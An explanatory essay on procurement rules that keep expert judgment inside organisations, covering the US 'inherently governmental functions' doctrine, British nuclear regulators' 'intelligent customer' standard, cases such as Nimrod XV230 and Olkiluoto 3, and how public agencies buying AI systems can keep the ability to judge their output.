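# Intelligent customers and inherently governmental functions: procurement rules that keep judgment in-house, and their application to AI vendors

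## Why a buyer needs expertise of its own

Governments contract out on a very large scale, paying outside firms to do work they could give to their own staff. In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the political scientist Donald Kettl (2016) put federal spending on contracts at $439 billion in the 2015 fiscal year, or 37.6 percent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year. Contractors build weapons, run laboratories, check the backgrounds of government employees and write the studies on which officials base policy.

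Two bodies of rules limit how much of its judgment an organisation may hand over to contractors. American procurement law forbids federal agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions", work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. British nuclear regulators expect a company that runs a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and judge the work it buys. Both reflect the worry that an organisation which buys in too much of its expertise will lose the ability to tell good work from bad. Public agencies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that draft, analyse and recommend, and it is an open question whether rules written for human contractors can keep judgment inside the agency.

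### The make-or-buy choice

Managers call the choice between doing work in-house and contracting it out "make or buy". In the usual account, which Human Factors 101's *The "Intelligent Customer"* gives for hazardous industries, an organisation keeps its core tasks and buys the rest from firms that do them more efficiently. Economists add that buying works best when the buyer can easily define the product and write the definition into a contract, as it can with printer paper but not with a safety study. A buyer can also bargain hard when many sellers want its business, but has to take what it gets when there is only one seller and that seller has plenty of other customers.

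Steven Kelman, who ran the White House's procurement policy office from 1993 to 1997, wrote in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that contracting changes what a government has to worry about but does not remove the worry. He sets a fairly low bar for what a buyer must know. An agency that buys computers need not know how to make one, but it does need to work out its requirements, choose a good supplier and manage the contract after signing. By his figures, contracts accounted for 94 percent of the Department of Energy's budget and 78 percent of NASA's in the early 2000s. He argued that for such agencies, managing contracts had become a core skill that senior officials could no longer leave to a back office.

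Kelman's distinction between producing and buying works well for computers, but much less well when the product is expert judgment. Suppose a highways agency hires a consultancy to find out whether an old bridge can carry heavier lorries, and nobody left at the agency can read a structural calculation. The agency asks about the strength of the deck but forgets the foundations, because no one on its staff knows that a river can wash them out. The consultancy's two-hundred-page report concludes that the bridge is sound. An official can confirm that the report came on time and contains every chapter in the contract, but cannot tell whether the consultants assumed less rust than there is. A year later, the agency wants a different firm, but the first firm holds the computer model of the bridge and employs everyone who understands it. The agency may need that firm's help even to write the new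 tender.

### From the Bell Report to the "smart buyer"

American officials described this predicament more than sixty years ago. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to over $10 billion, and outside institutions did more than 80 percent of the work. President John F. Kennedy asked for a review in July 1961, and the Bureau of the Budget produced the *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and NASA head James Webb, whose agencies were among the government's largest buyers of research, signed it with him.

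Bell and his colleagues thought that heavy reliance on contracts was in the national interest. But they held that full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress must decide what work to undertake, who should do it, when, and at what cost, and must be able to supervise the work and evaluate the results. They wrote that in places, above all in the Department of Defense, the government had come "dangerously close" to letting contract employees do the job of senior officials, though they believed that agencies were already correcting this.

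Bell's group argued that decisions should be reserved to officials, and that those officials must be competent to make them, so that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". If an official signs whatever a consultant recommends because he cannot assess it, the consultant is in effect making the decision. The group also noticed that buyers who cannot judge the substance of a contractor's work check whether the contractor followed administrative and financial procedures instead, as the highways official does when he counts chapters.

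They also warned that a series of contracts, each fully justified on its own merits, may together weaken the government's ability to manage its programmes. No review of a single contract would catch this. The Bureau of the Budget therefore focused its remedies on people more than paperwork, proposing better pay for senior scientists and engineers, more challenging work for government laboratories, and a store of technical knowledge inside the civil service. The government had to become a "sophisticated buyer", one that knows what it wants and how to get it. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, reported that he had approved the findings and sent them to every department head for action, and he pressed Congress to raise federal salaries that same session.

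In *Sharing Power* (1993), Kettl examined a government that had run its major post-war programmes through partnerships with private firms, and identified what students of American procurement still call the "smart buyer" problem. Vann's *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem* (2011) summarises the charge that governments had embraced the promise of markets without building the capacity to judge what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what they had bought. Kettl's 2016 testimony illustrates the last difficulty with a company that checked the backgrounds of federal employees and earned part of its fee according to how many security clearances it approved. Investigators later found that it had certified unfinished checks as complete, which a buyer could not have detected by counting finished files.

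Kettl's own remedy was that "being a smart buyer requires smart employees". The evidence for it is less clear-cut. Vann studied five federal cases and found that a government seldom behaves as one buyer. The offices that run a programme, sign its contracts and control its budget each have their own rules and habits, so an agency can employ people who understand a purchase and still buy badly because their knowledge doesn't reach the other offices. *What to Buy (2013)*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, compared five features of more than 200 contracts for information technology services with the ratings of the 120 federal investments to which they belonged, and found no significant correlation. One of the five was the programme manager's qualification, which is about as close as such data come to measuring the buyer's own expertise. This suggests that certification alone may not solve the problem,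 but it does not settle whether deeper technical knowledge would. The senior executives interviewed for the dissertation consistently said that they found it difficult to define what they needed from such services.

### Contractors on British nuclear sites

In Britain, concern about buyers' expertise began in the nuclear industry. Until the 1990s, most operators of nuclear sites were state-owned bodies with large technical staffs and secure finances. Reorganisation and privatisation then pushed them to cut staff and contract out more of their work.

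Dounreay, a research and reprocessing site in the far north of Scotland, was an early test. In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable and left the site's fuel-processing area without power for 16 hours, according to The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. Safety and environmental regulators then audited the site. Their remit included "the effects of contractorisation", according to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. They made 143 recommendations and suspected that the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, had been running plants without clearly knowing some of the risks. The chief inspector, Laurence Williams, called the authority "over-dependent" on contractors, as The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* reported. His team found that four years of reorganisation had weakened the site's management and technical base, though he judged the site safe at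 the time. Nuclear Engineering International listed contracting alongside the loss of experienced workers and blurred responsibility for safety, and an audit of one site cannot separate the effects of the three.

The following year the same inspectors audited British Energy, which had taken over the country's more modern nuclear power stations in 1996. Their audit is public in the United States because the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, filed a copy with the US nuclear regulator. British Energy ran its stations through two subsidiaries, and both had cut staff because they expected less work. At one, the work did not shrink as planned, so managers hired contractors, including former employees who had just taken severance pay. That subsidiary had never formally established the minimum set of skills it had to keep. The other kept a register of qualified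 people, but in some technical fields everyone listed was a contractor.

The inspectors found no immediate danger. They praised the quality of the remaining staff, and some groups said the cuts had sharpened their work. But the inspectors required both subsidiaries to halt further reductions until the companies could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that the changes would not harm safety. A regulator could now check, post by post, for the erosion of in-house expertise that Bell's group had feared in 1962.

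### Who must decide, and who must understand

Bell's group wanted officials to make the decisions and understand them. The American rules emphasize making the decisions, and the British rules emphasize understanding them.

The American rule is mainly about who must decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* traces the main statutory definition to a 1998 act. The definition covers work that requires discretion in using federal authority or value judgments in making federal decisions. It excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice, opinions or recommendations. A contractor may therefore write the whole analysis and recommend a decision, as long as a federal employee makes the decision. The definition does not require that employee to be able to understand the analysis. Later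 guidance on "critical functions", which an agency needs in order to keep control of its mission, partly fills this gap.

The British rule mainly concerns what a buyer's own staff must understand. A nuclear operator may buy in a great deal of analysis if its staff know enough to challenge it. The British Energy audit describes this expertise as enough knowledge inside the company to understand the plant's safety features and to set and enforce standards, rather than commercial skill in handling contractors. It says in-house staff should be able to notice what a safety case (the documented argument that a plant is safe to run) has left out.

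An agency can meet either demand without meeting the other. If a highways official signs the bridge report without reading it, a public servant has made the decision, but nobody in the agency has understood the report. If the agency's engineers understand the whole report but let the consultancy choose when to close the bridge, the decision has been made outside the agency. British regulators would object to this second arrangement as well, because they also require an operator to control its site through its own staff.

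People still disagree about how much a buyer needs to understand. The 1999 inspectors asked whether the buyer could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and when it had last done so. Kelman would think that test excessive for most purchases. British regulators themselves later set a milder one in 2013 guidance, quoted by Human Factors 101, under which the operator must know enough to question a contractor's safety analysis and see its limits, but need not be able to carry out the detailed analysis itself. That standard seems more workable, although staff who never do such analysis may lose the ability to question it after some years.

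The British rule applies to companies that hold a licence for a nuclear site, not to government departments. It rests on the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which makes the licensee liable, up to set limits, for injury or damage from a nuclear accident, whether or not it was at fault. The licensee cannot legally pass that liability to a contractor. A ministry that buys software has no such licence to lose. Public agencies outside the nuclear industry could adopt the intelligent customer standard, but no regulator would enforce it.

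### What an agency buys from an AI vendor

An AI vendor sells or licenses an AI system to an agency, directly or inside another product. The agency usually gets a hosted model, an AI feature inside other software, or an agent. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to the vendor or a cloud provider, and the agency pays for access. Staff send it questions and documents and get text back, while the vendor decides when to update or retire the model. An AI feature inside other software might be a button that summarises a case file in a records system. It can arrive with a routine update to a product the agency chose years earlier for other reasons, in which case nobody at the agency specified it. An agent carries out a process. To process a permit application, it might look up the applicant's records, ask for a missing document, draft a decision and pass the file on. A person may check some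 of the steps or none.

Kettl thought off-the-shelf products were easier for a government to buy because both the goods and their prices are more transparent. AI systems are often sold like such products, with a standard licence and a list price, but they supply something closer to the bridge consultants' work: analysis, advice and sometimes the draft of the decision itself. An agency can learn little from a price list and a demonstration about how the system will handle its own cases. Like the official who counted chapters, staff who cannot judge the system's output can confirm only that an answer arrived and that it looks complete.

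Few agencies could build a large AI model, and on Kelman's view few need to. The inspectors' test is harder to dismiss when applied to the work the model takes over. If the vendor withdrew the system soon after the permit office adopted it, the office could still assess applications, because the people who used to do so would still work there. After some years, when the experienced assessors had retired and their successors had been trained only to review drafts, the office might no longer be able to assess applications itself, and it would have trouble telling a good draft from a bad one.

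## The intelligent customer rule in British nuclear regulation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over the regulation of Britain's nuclear sites in 2014. It grants site licences to companies, and each licensee is legally responsible for safety on its site. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), ONR's guide for its own inspectors (NS-TAST-GD-049), explains what ONR expects of licensees that use contractors. This edition, issue 7.2, is current and due for review in July 2029. ONR's handbook for companies that want a licence, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), still cites it.

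A licensee cannot pass its responsibility for safety to contractors, so ONR expects it to keep enough competent people to understand its site's hazards and to judge any work it buys that could affect them. ONR adds that decisions about contractors in several hazardous industries contributed directly to accidents and near misses, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

### Five abilities

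Before any contract exists, an intelligent customer must be able to "understand where and when work is needed". If only the manufacturer's service engineers can tell that a reactor's cooling pumps are wearing out, the seller in effect decides when the licensee buys. ONR's inspectors ask a licensee to explain how it judges that it needs outside expertise.

The licensee must then be able to specify the work. For the pumps, it has to know how much water they must deliver and in what conditions they must keep running. The highways agency in the earlier example failed at this step when it forgot to ask about the bridge's foundations. ONR's *Supply chain management arrangements for the procurement of nuclear safety related items* (2024) encourages buyers to draw on suppliers' knowledge of manufacturing, and lets a supplier write the technical specification. But competent staff on the buyer's side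 should review the draft before anyone signs the contract, and confirm that it meets the needs of the plant's safety case.

Setting suitable standards is a separate ability, because a specification can describe the right pump without defining how well it must be made. For the items most important to safety, ONR warns that complying with established design codes may not be enough and that the buyer may need extra inspections.

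The licensee must also supervise and control the work while it is under way. ONR's inspection guide *LC 26* (2025) distinguishes control, which is largely procedural and keeps the work in line with plans and instructions, from supervision, which means watching and guiding the people who do the work. Both get harder when a contractor subcontracts parts of the job, so ONR advises licensees to avoid unnecessarily long supply chains.

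Finally, the licensee must be able to review, evaluate and accept the finished work. It may bring in outside experts to help check it, but its own intelligent customer must formally accept the result. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) repeats the definition and adds that the licensee must also "own the outputs", so a licensee that has accepted the pumps can't treat a later fault as solely the manufacturer's responsibility.

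For comparison, ONR quotes a shorter definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that writes international nuclear safety standards. The IAEA defines an intelligent customer as an organisation or individual competent to specify the scope and standard of a product or service and later assess whether the delivery meets the specification. This covers the beginning and end of a purchase, but not recognising that the work is needed or supervising it.

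Supervision matters most where finished work hides defects. Once concrete has set around badly placed steel, an inspector may have no easy way to detect the mistake. ONR's longer definition gives the licensee a reason to have someone present when the steel is placed. ONR also treats the capability as belonging to the whole licensee, spread across several trained people, whereas the IAEA's wording would allow one person to qualify.

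### How the capabilities fit together

ONR uses the term "intelligent customer" alongside several others that are easy to confuse with it.

| Term | Meaning | Place in the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear baseline | The posts and roles that can affect nuclear safety, with the number and competence of people they need | The widest group |
| Core safety capability | The knowledge, experience and resources a licensee must keep within its own organisation to control nuclear safety at all times | Part of the nuclear baseline |
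| Design authority | The function that understands the plant's design and keeps it sound for the plant's whole life | Part of the core safety capability |
| Intelligent customer | The ability to specify, supervise and accept contractors' work | Part of the core safety capability; overlaps with the design authority when the work concerns the design |
| Controlling mind | The licensee itself, as the body that makes and carries out its own decisions on safety | The whole company |

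At a power station, a technician who maintains a safety system belongs in the nuclear baseline, because a mistake could disable the system. The engineer who decides whether to accept a contractor's welding on a pipe acts as an intelligent customer. A colleague in the design authority knows why the pipe is as thick as it is, and can refuse a proposal to make it thinner. Intelligent customer roles also exist outside engineering, and ONR's list of typical areas includes procurement, training, IT management and the board of directors.

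The design authority exists because nuclear plants last for decades and are modified over that time. Engineers who alter a component without knowing its purpose can remove a protection designed in forty years earlier. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) therefore calls for a function that is independent of the people who run the plant and reports to the board. It should have the power to approve or reject design changes and to recommend that operations stop. Its staff need to know the design, the research behind it, and the assumptions in the calculations. For submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, a separate body holds the design authority, and the licensee has to co-operate with it.

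"Controlling mind" refers to who makes the decisions. Many licensees belong to larger groups, and a parent company that funds a site might also want to run it. ONR tells licence applicants that they must show they will have independent authority on the site, whatever the parent's role in strategy and funding. The licensee may share a central technical department with the rest of the group if it keeps ultimate responsibility and enough expertise to judge the department's work. ONR calls the licensee's board the "ultimate" intelligent customer and expects directors to be trained for the role.

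If the parent company's finance department could overrule a licensee's excellent engineers on safety, the licensee would have an intelligent customer capability but would not be the controlling mind.

### Who counts as in-house

ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure source of core safety capability, but does not insist on it. Embedded contractors may count towards that capability and may even act as intelligent customers. They come from outside firms but go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks, train and work under its arrangements, and need no more supervision than employees. ONR also expects the licensee's line management, disciplinary process and succession planning to cover them.

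A responsible designer is an organisation, often the one that originally designed the plant, with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of systems that matter to safety. It may understand the reactor better than anyone at the licensee, but ONR says that the licensee should always regard it as a "key external resource" and never as part of the core safety capability.

This makes more sense if the aim is control than if it is simply to have the most knowledgeable people close at hand. The licensee's managers direct an embedded engineer's daily work and can assess or discipline the engineer. The designer's engineers answer to the designer, which may have other customers and its own commercial interests. The designer may also go bankrupt or change hands, and ONR asks licensees to plan for both. Inspectors also check that the designer cannot bypass the design authority by dealing directly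 with the people who operate the plant.

This distinction is harder to maintain in a new reactor project, because at the start the designer holds much of the knowledge and the licensee has few staff. ONR accepts this but expects a plan for transferring knowledge to the licensee, so that the licensee's capability grows and the designer's role shrinks as the project moves through construction and into operation. The 2026 handbook allows a new design authority to supplement its expertise with the designer's under a formal arrangement, but the licensee must still control and approve every design decision.

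Some components, such as reactor pressure vessels, take so long to make that a developer may order them years before there is a licensee. The eventual licensee then has to accept components it did not specify or see being made. If a future operator has placed the order, ONR expects it to act as the intelligent customer in the meantime. ONR also prefers an independent third party to certify the buyer's management system.

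Even when embedded contractors count as in-house, their employer can still withdraw them, so ONR takes several precautions. The nuclear baseline must show which roles contractors hold. Replacing one qualified employee with another does not normally require a formal review of organisational change, but replacing an employee with a contractor does. A parent company that has lent staff to the licensee cannot take them back, individually or as a group, unless arrangements are in place to preserve the capability.

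ONR sets no maximum share of contractors. It asks the licensee to justify its balance of contractors and employees, and asks inspectors to check that enough of the licensee's own employees remain to sustain its intelligent customer and design authority functions. A licensee whose experts in some field are all contractors, as happened at British Energy in 1999, could try to show that they are all embedded, but it would struggle to pass the inspectors' check.

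### Deciding what to contract out

ONR's seven principles on contractors require a licensee to maintain its core safety capability, stay accountable for contractors' work, and have a policy on what it buys. It must also keep an intelligent customer capability for all contracted work that may affect nuclear safety, choose competent firms, make sure their workers understand the hazards, and check that the work meets the required standard in practice.

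The policy is like a "make or buy" policy in any other industry, except that it must consider how contracting will affect nuclear safety in both the short and the long term. Cost may influence the choice but may not override safety. ONR is warier when a licensee proposes to hire a firm to manage an activity rather than just carry out tasks within it, and inspectors may then ask whether the licensee can still control that activity.

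ONR also recognises that a long-established licensee may have come to use more and more contractors without adopting a coherent policy. Such a licensee has to justify its current use of contractors. This is the cumulative weakening that Bell's group warned of in 1962. British inspectors know one version of it as "salami slicing", which *LC 36*, an ONR inspection guide updated in April 2026, describes as making a significant change through a series of smaller proposals. The guide tells inspectors to check that licensees assess the cumulative effect. This partly provides a review across contracts, but it depends on the licensee recording the small changes.

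A licensee must also work out how badly losing a contractor would affect it. ONR asks for a structured vulnerability assessment that covers how scarce the contractor's skills are, how many other buyers want them, how much the job depends on knowledge of the site, and how quickly the licensee could find a qualified replacement. The highways agency would do badly on such an assessment because it depends on the firm that holds its bridge model.

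ONR allows a licensee to depend on a single specialist supplier for essential safety work, but the licensee has to identify the dependence, justify it and say what it would do if the contract ended. For example, its own staff could keep the plant in a safe condition until a replacement arrived, which requires less than doing the contractor's whole job. The assessment should lead to actions that managers monitor, and the licensee should review it regularly. It also covers employees, because a licensee whose only expert in a field is nearing retirement has much the same problem as one with a single supplier.

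When choosing a contractor, the licensee needs evidence that the contractor's workers are as well qualified as the licensee's own staff would have to be for the same role. This applies to off-site work and to subcontractors. The contractor's workers must understand why their task matters to nuclear safety and know the limits of their authority. ONR wants firms with a long-term presence to take part in the licensee's safety briefings and audits, so that they become part of its safety culture.

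### Matching oversight to risk

ONR allows a graded approach, in which the licensee sets the level of oversight according to the work's significance for nuclear safety, the checking it has already done, and the contractor's ability and track record. Modifying a reactor's shutdown system therefore needs closer supervision than repainting an office, and a firm that has proved reliable may get lighter supervision. ONR applies a similar idea to whole organisations, so a small research reactor with few staff may rely more on outside technical support than a power station could.

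The graded approach keeps the rule practical, but the licensee must first recognise which jobs are significant. A licensee that has lost its expertise in a field may class a dangerous job as routine and then, following its own procedures, supervise it too lightly.

ONR's inspectors test the capability by asking about selected contracts. The 2024 guide suggests that they ask how the licensee knew it needed outside help, how it derived the specification, and how it assessed the technical quality of the bids. It also suggests asking why the chosen firm was suitable, how the licensee monitored the effect of the work on safety, and how it decided that the result was good enough. An official who had checked only that a report contained the right number of chapters would struggle to answer most of these questions.

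Inspectors also look for evidence of how the organisation copes from day to day. ONR wants to know whether staff have the time and skill their roles require, not just whether every post is filled. It suggests that licensees track backlogs, excessive working hours and the quality of their output. It does not expect a detailed analysis of every task, because that would be impracticable.

### When a contractor writes the safety case

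ONR illustrates the rule with a safety case that an outside firm writes for the licensee. The licensee must be able to check that the firm's analysts are fit for the job, that their method is sound, and that they started from the right data and assumptions. It must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge the work, and show that it exercised control in practice. It should also be able to lead in presenting the argument to the regulator. ONR adds, as British regulators had in 2013, that the licensee need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

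Suppose the contractor calculates how hot the fuel would get if the main cooling pumps failed. The licensee first checks that the analysts have done this kind of work before and that their computer program suits this kind of failure. It then checks the inputs. The contractor has assumed that a backup pump starts within ten seconds, as the manufacturer's manual says. The station's maintenance staff know that it has lately been taking twenty, which a specialist elsewhere could miss even if they ran the calculation perfectly.

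The licensee sends the analysis back, and the contractor repeats it with the slower pump. The new result shows that the fuel stays cool enough only if the reactor runs below a certain power. The licensee must recognise that the operators therefore need a new limit. When ONR's inspectors discuss the case, the licensee's own people must be able to explain why the plant is safe and where the safety margin is small. The contractor could presumably help with fine points of the calculation, but a manager who passed it every question would not be leading the presentation.

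This standard works well for errors like the one in the example, where an assumption about the plant is wrong. It works less well for a mistake inside the computer program, which someone who has never run such a program may have no way to suspect. ONR allows outside experts to assist with assurance, so the licensee could hire a second firm to check the first. The licensee would then have to be an intelligent customer for the second firm's work too.

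ONR is somewhat stricter about the plant's design. It says a design authority should have detailed knowledge of the design calculations and be able to reproduce them if necessary. In a footnote, however, ONR accepts that licensees will normally meet this expectation through a close contract with the responsible designer. In both cases, the licensee can contract out the detailed calculations as long as it keeps the knowledge to oversee them.

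Staff also have to be able to read and follow the safety case. In June 2026 ONR updated its safety-case guidance as part of what it calls a reset. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the change should help licensees simplify how they produce and maintain safety cases, and it favours documents that support safe operation over those written mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. A shorter and clearer safety case should be easier for in-house staff to challenge, whoever wrote it.

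### What the law requires

The guides are not law, so a licensee does not break the law merely by departing from the 2024 guide. ONR writes them to help its inspectors reach consistent judgments. It publishes them to be open and to let companies know what to expect, according to its October 2025 introduction to the series.

The licence conditions are binding. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary for safety, and licences typically carry 36 standard ones. Two of these matter most to the intelligent customer rule.

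Condition 36, on organisational capability, requires the licensee to keep "adequate financial and human resources" to run its site safely. The licensee must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify each change by its safety significance, and document why it is safe.

Condition 26 requires suitably qualified and experienced people, appointed by the licensee, to control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. Operations include maintenance and testing as well as running the plant. A contractor's employees may do the work, but the licensee must decide who is fit to oversee it.

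Neither condition contains the phrase "intelligent customer", so inspectors infer the rule from the requirement for "adequate" human resources. If a site depends on contractors and nobody at the licensee can judge their work, inspectors can conclude that the licensee's human resources are not adequate. The guide describes what adequate resources would be. European practice supports this reading. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, through which national regulators agree common safety levels, holds that a licensee must keep enough competent staff in-house to specify, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work.

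This arrangement lets a fuel factory and a power station meet the same condition in different ways. It also leaves much to the inspector's judgment, so a licensee cannot be certain in advance how many experts will be enough.

The Act gives licensees a strong reason to be cautious. ONR reminds its inspectors that if a contractor on the site breaches a licence condition, both the contractor and the licensee commit an offence.

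The wider system is under review. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the government committed to implementing all 47 recommendations of a taskforce on nuclear regulation. In April 2026, ONR told applicants that the response to the taskforce might significantly change the regulatory environment for new nuclear projects.

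### What ONR can do when capability is lacking

ONR has most leverage before a company gets its licence. An applicant doesn't need its full organisation in place when it applies, but it must have a credible plan for building one. ONR may ask it to spend a period "shadow working", which means running its management arrangements as though the licence were already in force. If shortfalls remain, ONR explains them and gives the applicant a chance to fix them. If that fails, ONR can refuse the licence. ONR says applicants have no statutory right of appeal, although they can ask it to review its process or seek judicial review.

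A licence cannot pass from one company to another, so a new operator of an existing site has to apply for its own. ONR expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, because they know the site.

Once a licence is in force, condition 36 allows ONR to require the licensee to submit its arrangements for managing organisational change. After approving those arrangements, ONR can prevent the licensee from altering them without its consent. It can also order the licensee to halt a reorganisation until ONR agrees to let it resume. Inspectors used this kind of remedy in 1999, when they required British Energy's subsidiaries to stop cutting staff.

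ONR can also withhold permission for the next stage of a project. It typically sets hold points before a licensee pours the first safety-related concrete, brings nuclear fuel to the site, or starts the reactor. A licensee without the people to oversee the next stage may have to wait, and delays are expensive on a large construction site. A licensee that breaches the conditions can be prosecuted. Directors may also be charged if a health and safety offence happened with their consent or through their neglect.

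The power to halt a change works best against a planned one, such as a redundancy programme or a proposal to contract out a department. Expertise can also be lost without a plan, as specialists retire and their posts stay empty. ONR then has to rely on the basic duty to maintain adequate resources, and on inspectors noticing the loss in time. ONR tells inspectors to watch for persistent staff shortages, people who remain unqualified for their posts for a long time, safety improvements left undone for lack of resources, and delayed maintenance. If the licensee has no good explanation, inspectors can escalate the matter, even where a parent company or public body controls the budget. But training an expert in reactor design takes many years, and an order from ONR cannot shorten that by much.

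## What happened when organisations could not oversee contractors

A licensee that employs experts to check its contractors' work pays twice for some of the same knowledge. Past failures are part of the justification. ONR's 2024 guide says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems in the construction of two nuclear power stations, Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France. However, the British inquiry that most closely examined a customer's failure to understand its contractor's work was about a military aircraft.

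### Nimrod XV230

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. A board of inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he set out his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

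The danger dated from about 1969, when the manufacturer fitted the hot pipe, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 added to the risk. The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to discover it, because rules introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. A project team inside the ministry did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years.

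According to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully, signed the work off. QinetiQ also signed it off, although its staff had not read any of the reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire risk as "tolerable".

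The ministry's team most clearly lacked the last two abilities ONR expects, supervising the work and judging whether to accept it. Haddon-Cave found that the team had failed to act as an "intelligent customer" at any stage and had "outsourced its thinking". He treated this as a cause of the loss because he believed a careful safety case would have exposed the hazard in time. He also held BAE Systems and QinetiQ responsible, and he blamed years of upheaval in the ministry, including a drive to cut costs by 20 percent in five years. BAE Systems, however, said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

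It is hard to tell whether the team mainly lacked knowledge or lacked time or care. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a former specialist at Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists heavy workloads and budget pressure among the reasons for the failure. An excellent engineer who has no time to read a report can oversee a contractor little better than someone who cannot understand it.

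A rule that only reserved the final decision for government staff would have made no difference to the Nimrod safety case. According to Haddon-Cave's own review, the ministry's team did the last phase, and public servants made the final mistake of deciding that the fire risk was tolerable. However, Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a nuclear industry conference that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case.

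The ministry did employ people who knew the aircraft well, but the crews and engineers at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. As in the American cases Vann studied, their knowledge never reached the buyers.

Haddon-Cave's remedy was stricter than ONR's rule, which lets a contractor write the safety case if the licensee can challenge it. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He accepted some outsourcing, but in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) he warned the oil industry that it can erode in-house skills and memory, and said that sensible outsourcing requires rigorous contracts and a customer that remains intelligent.

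Some railway experience supports the stricter remedy. In his 2017 speech he recalled evidence to the inquiry into the train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where an assistant chief inspector of railways called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. Bell's group had noticed something similar in Washington in 1962. Both railway witnesses were giving opinions based on experience, and neither had measured whether writing safety cases in-house led to fewer accidents.

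### Olkiluoto 3

TVO, a Finnish power company, already ran two reactors well when it ordered a third in December 2003. The contract with the French company Areva and its German partner Siemens was "turnkey", meaning the suppliers would hand over a finished plant. The reactor was an EPR, a new design that no one had started to build before. TVO held the licence and remained responsible for nuclear safety.

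The first problem was with the concrete slab under the reactor building, according to Routamo (2023) in *STUK’s views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto*, written for STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator. Several organisations had specified and tested the concrete in advance. While pouring it in 2005, the builders changed the mixture because the pumps kept clogging and the concrete risked drying out. TVO and STUK learned of the change months later, when the quality results arrived.

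STUK investigated for four months and found that Areva had often chosen the lowest bidders, many of them new to nuclear construction, and that nobody had overseen them as closely as they needed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The chain of command from TVO through the supplier to the subcontractors was too long, and managers could not step in at once to protect quality. The inquiry into the concrete stopped work for eight weeks, although nobody doubted the slab would meet the required standard.

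TVO mainly lacked the ability to supervise. Laaksonen (2011), the head of STUK, insisted in *Lessons for the next NPP projects* that a licensee must oversee construction in detail even under a turnkey contract. He observed that in Western nuclear projects generally, consultants often did this instead of the licensee's own staff. TVO was also persistently short of people who could review the plant's digital control systems.

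One of Laaksonen's examples shows why a buyer needs to understand a design as well as check parts against a specification. The plant was to have two different sets of diesel generators for emergency power, so that a single fault could not disable both. But separate supply chains bought identical air coolers for them from the same manufacturer, so extreme cold could have stopped both sets. Each cooler might have passed its own inspection, so to notice the problem, someone had to know why the generators were supposed to differ.

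These problems caused rework and delay, but STUK reported no accident. TVO had expected to start commercial operation in May 2009, but did not accept the plant from its suppliers until April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO completes Final Takeover of Olkiluoto 3*. Routamo credits the repeated checks by manufacturers, the supplier, TVO, outside inspectors and STUK with catching the faults.

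STUK blamed the quality problems partly on TVO and Areva, which it said had given subcontractors too little guidance. By 2011 the nuclear part of the plant was about four years late. STUK's Laaksonen attributed the delay mainly to an overambitious schedule, design work left unfinished when building began, and the inexperience of everyone involved in managing so large a project. He added that more and better-managed supervision of suppliers could have helped.

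Oedewald and Reiman (2011), in *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*, doubt that supervision was the main problem. They took part in investigations at the site and argue that no single organisation was to blame. When the project hired more quality inspectors, they found more faults, which soon overloaded the database for tracking them. Some subcontractors' foremen could not explain what their work had to do with nuclear safety. They were told to report any safety problem to their managers, but a foreman who did not know what a component was for might not recognise a safety problem.

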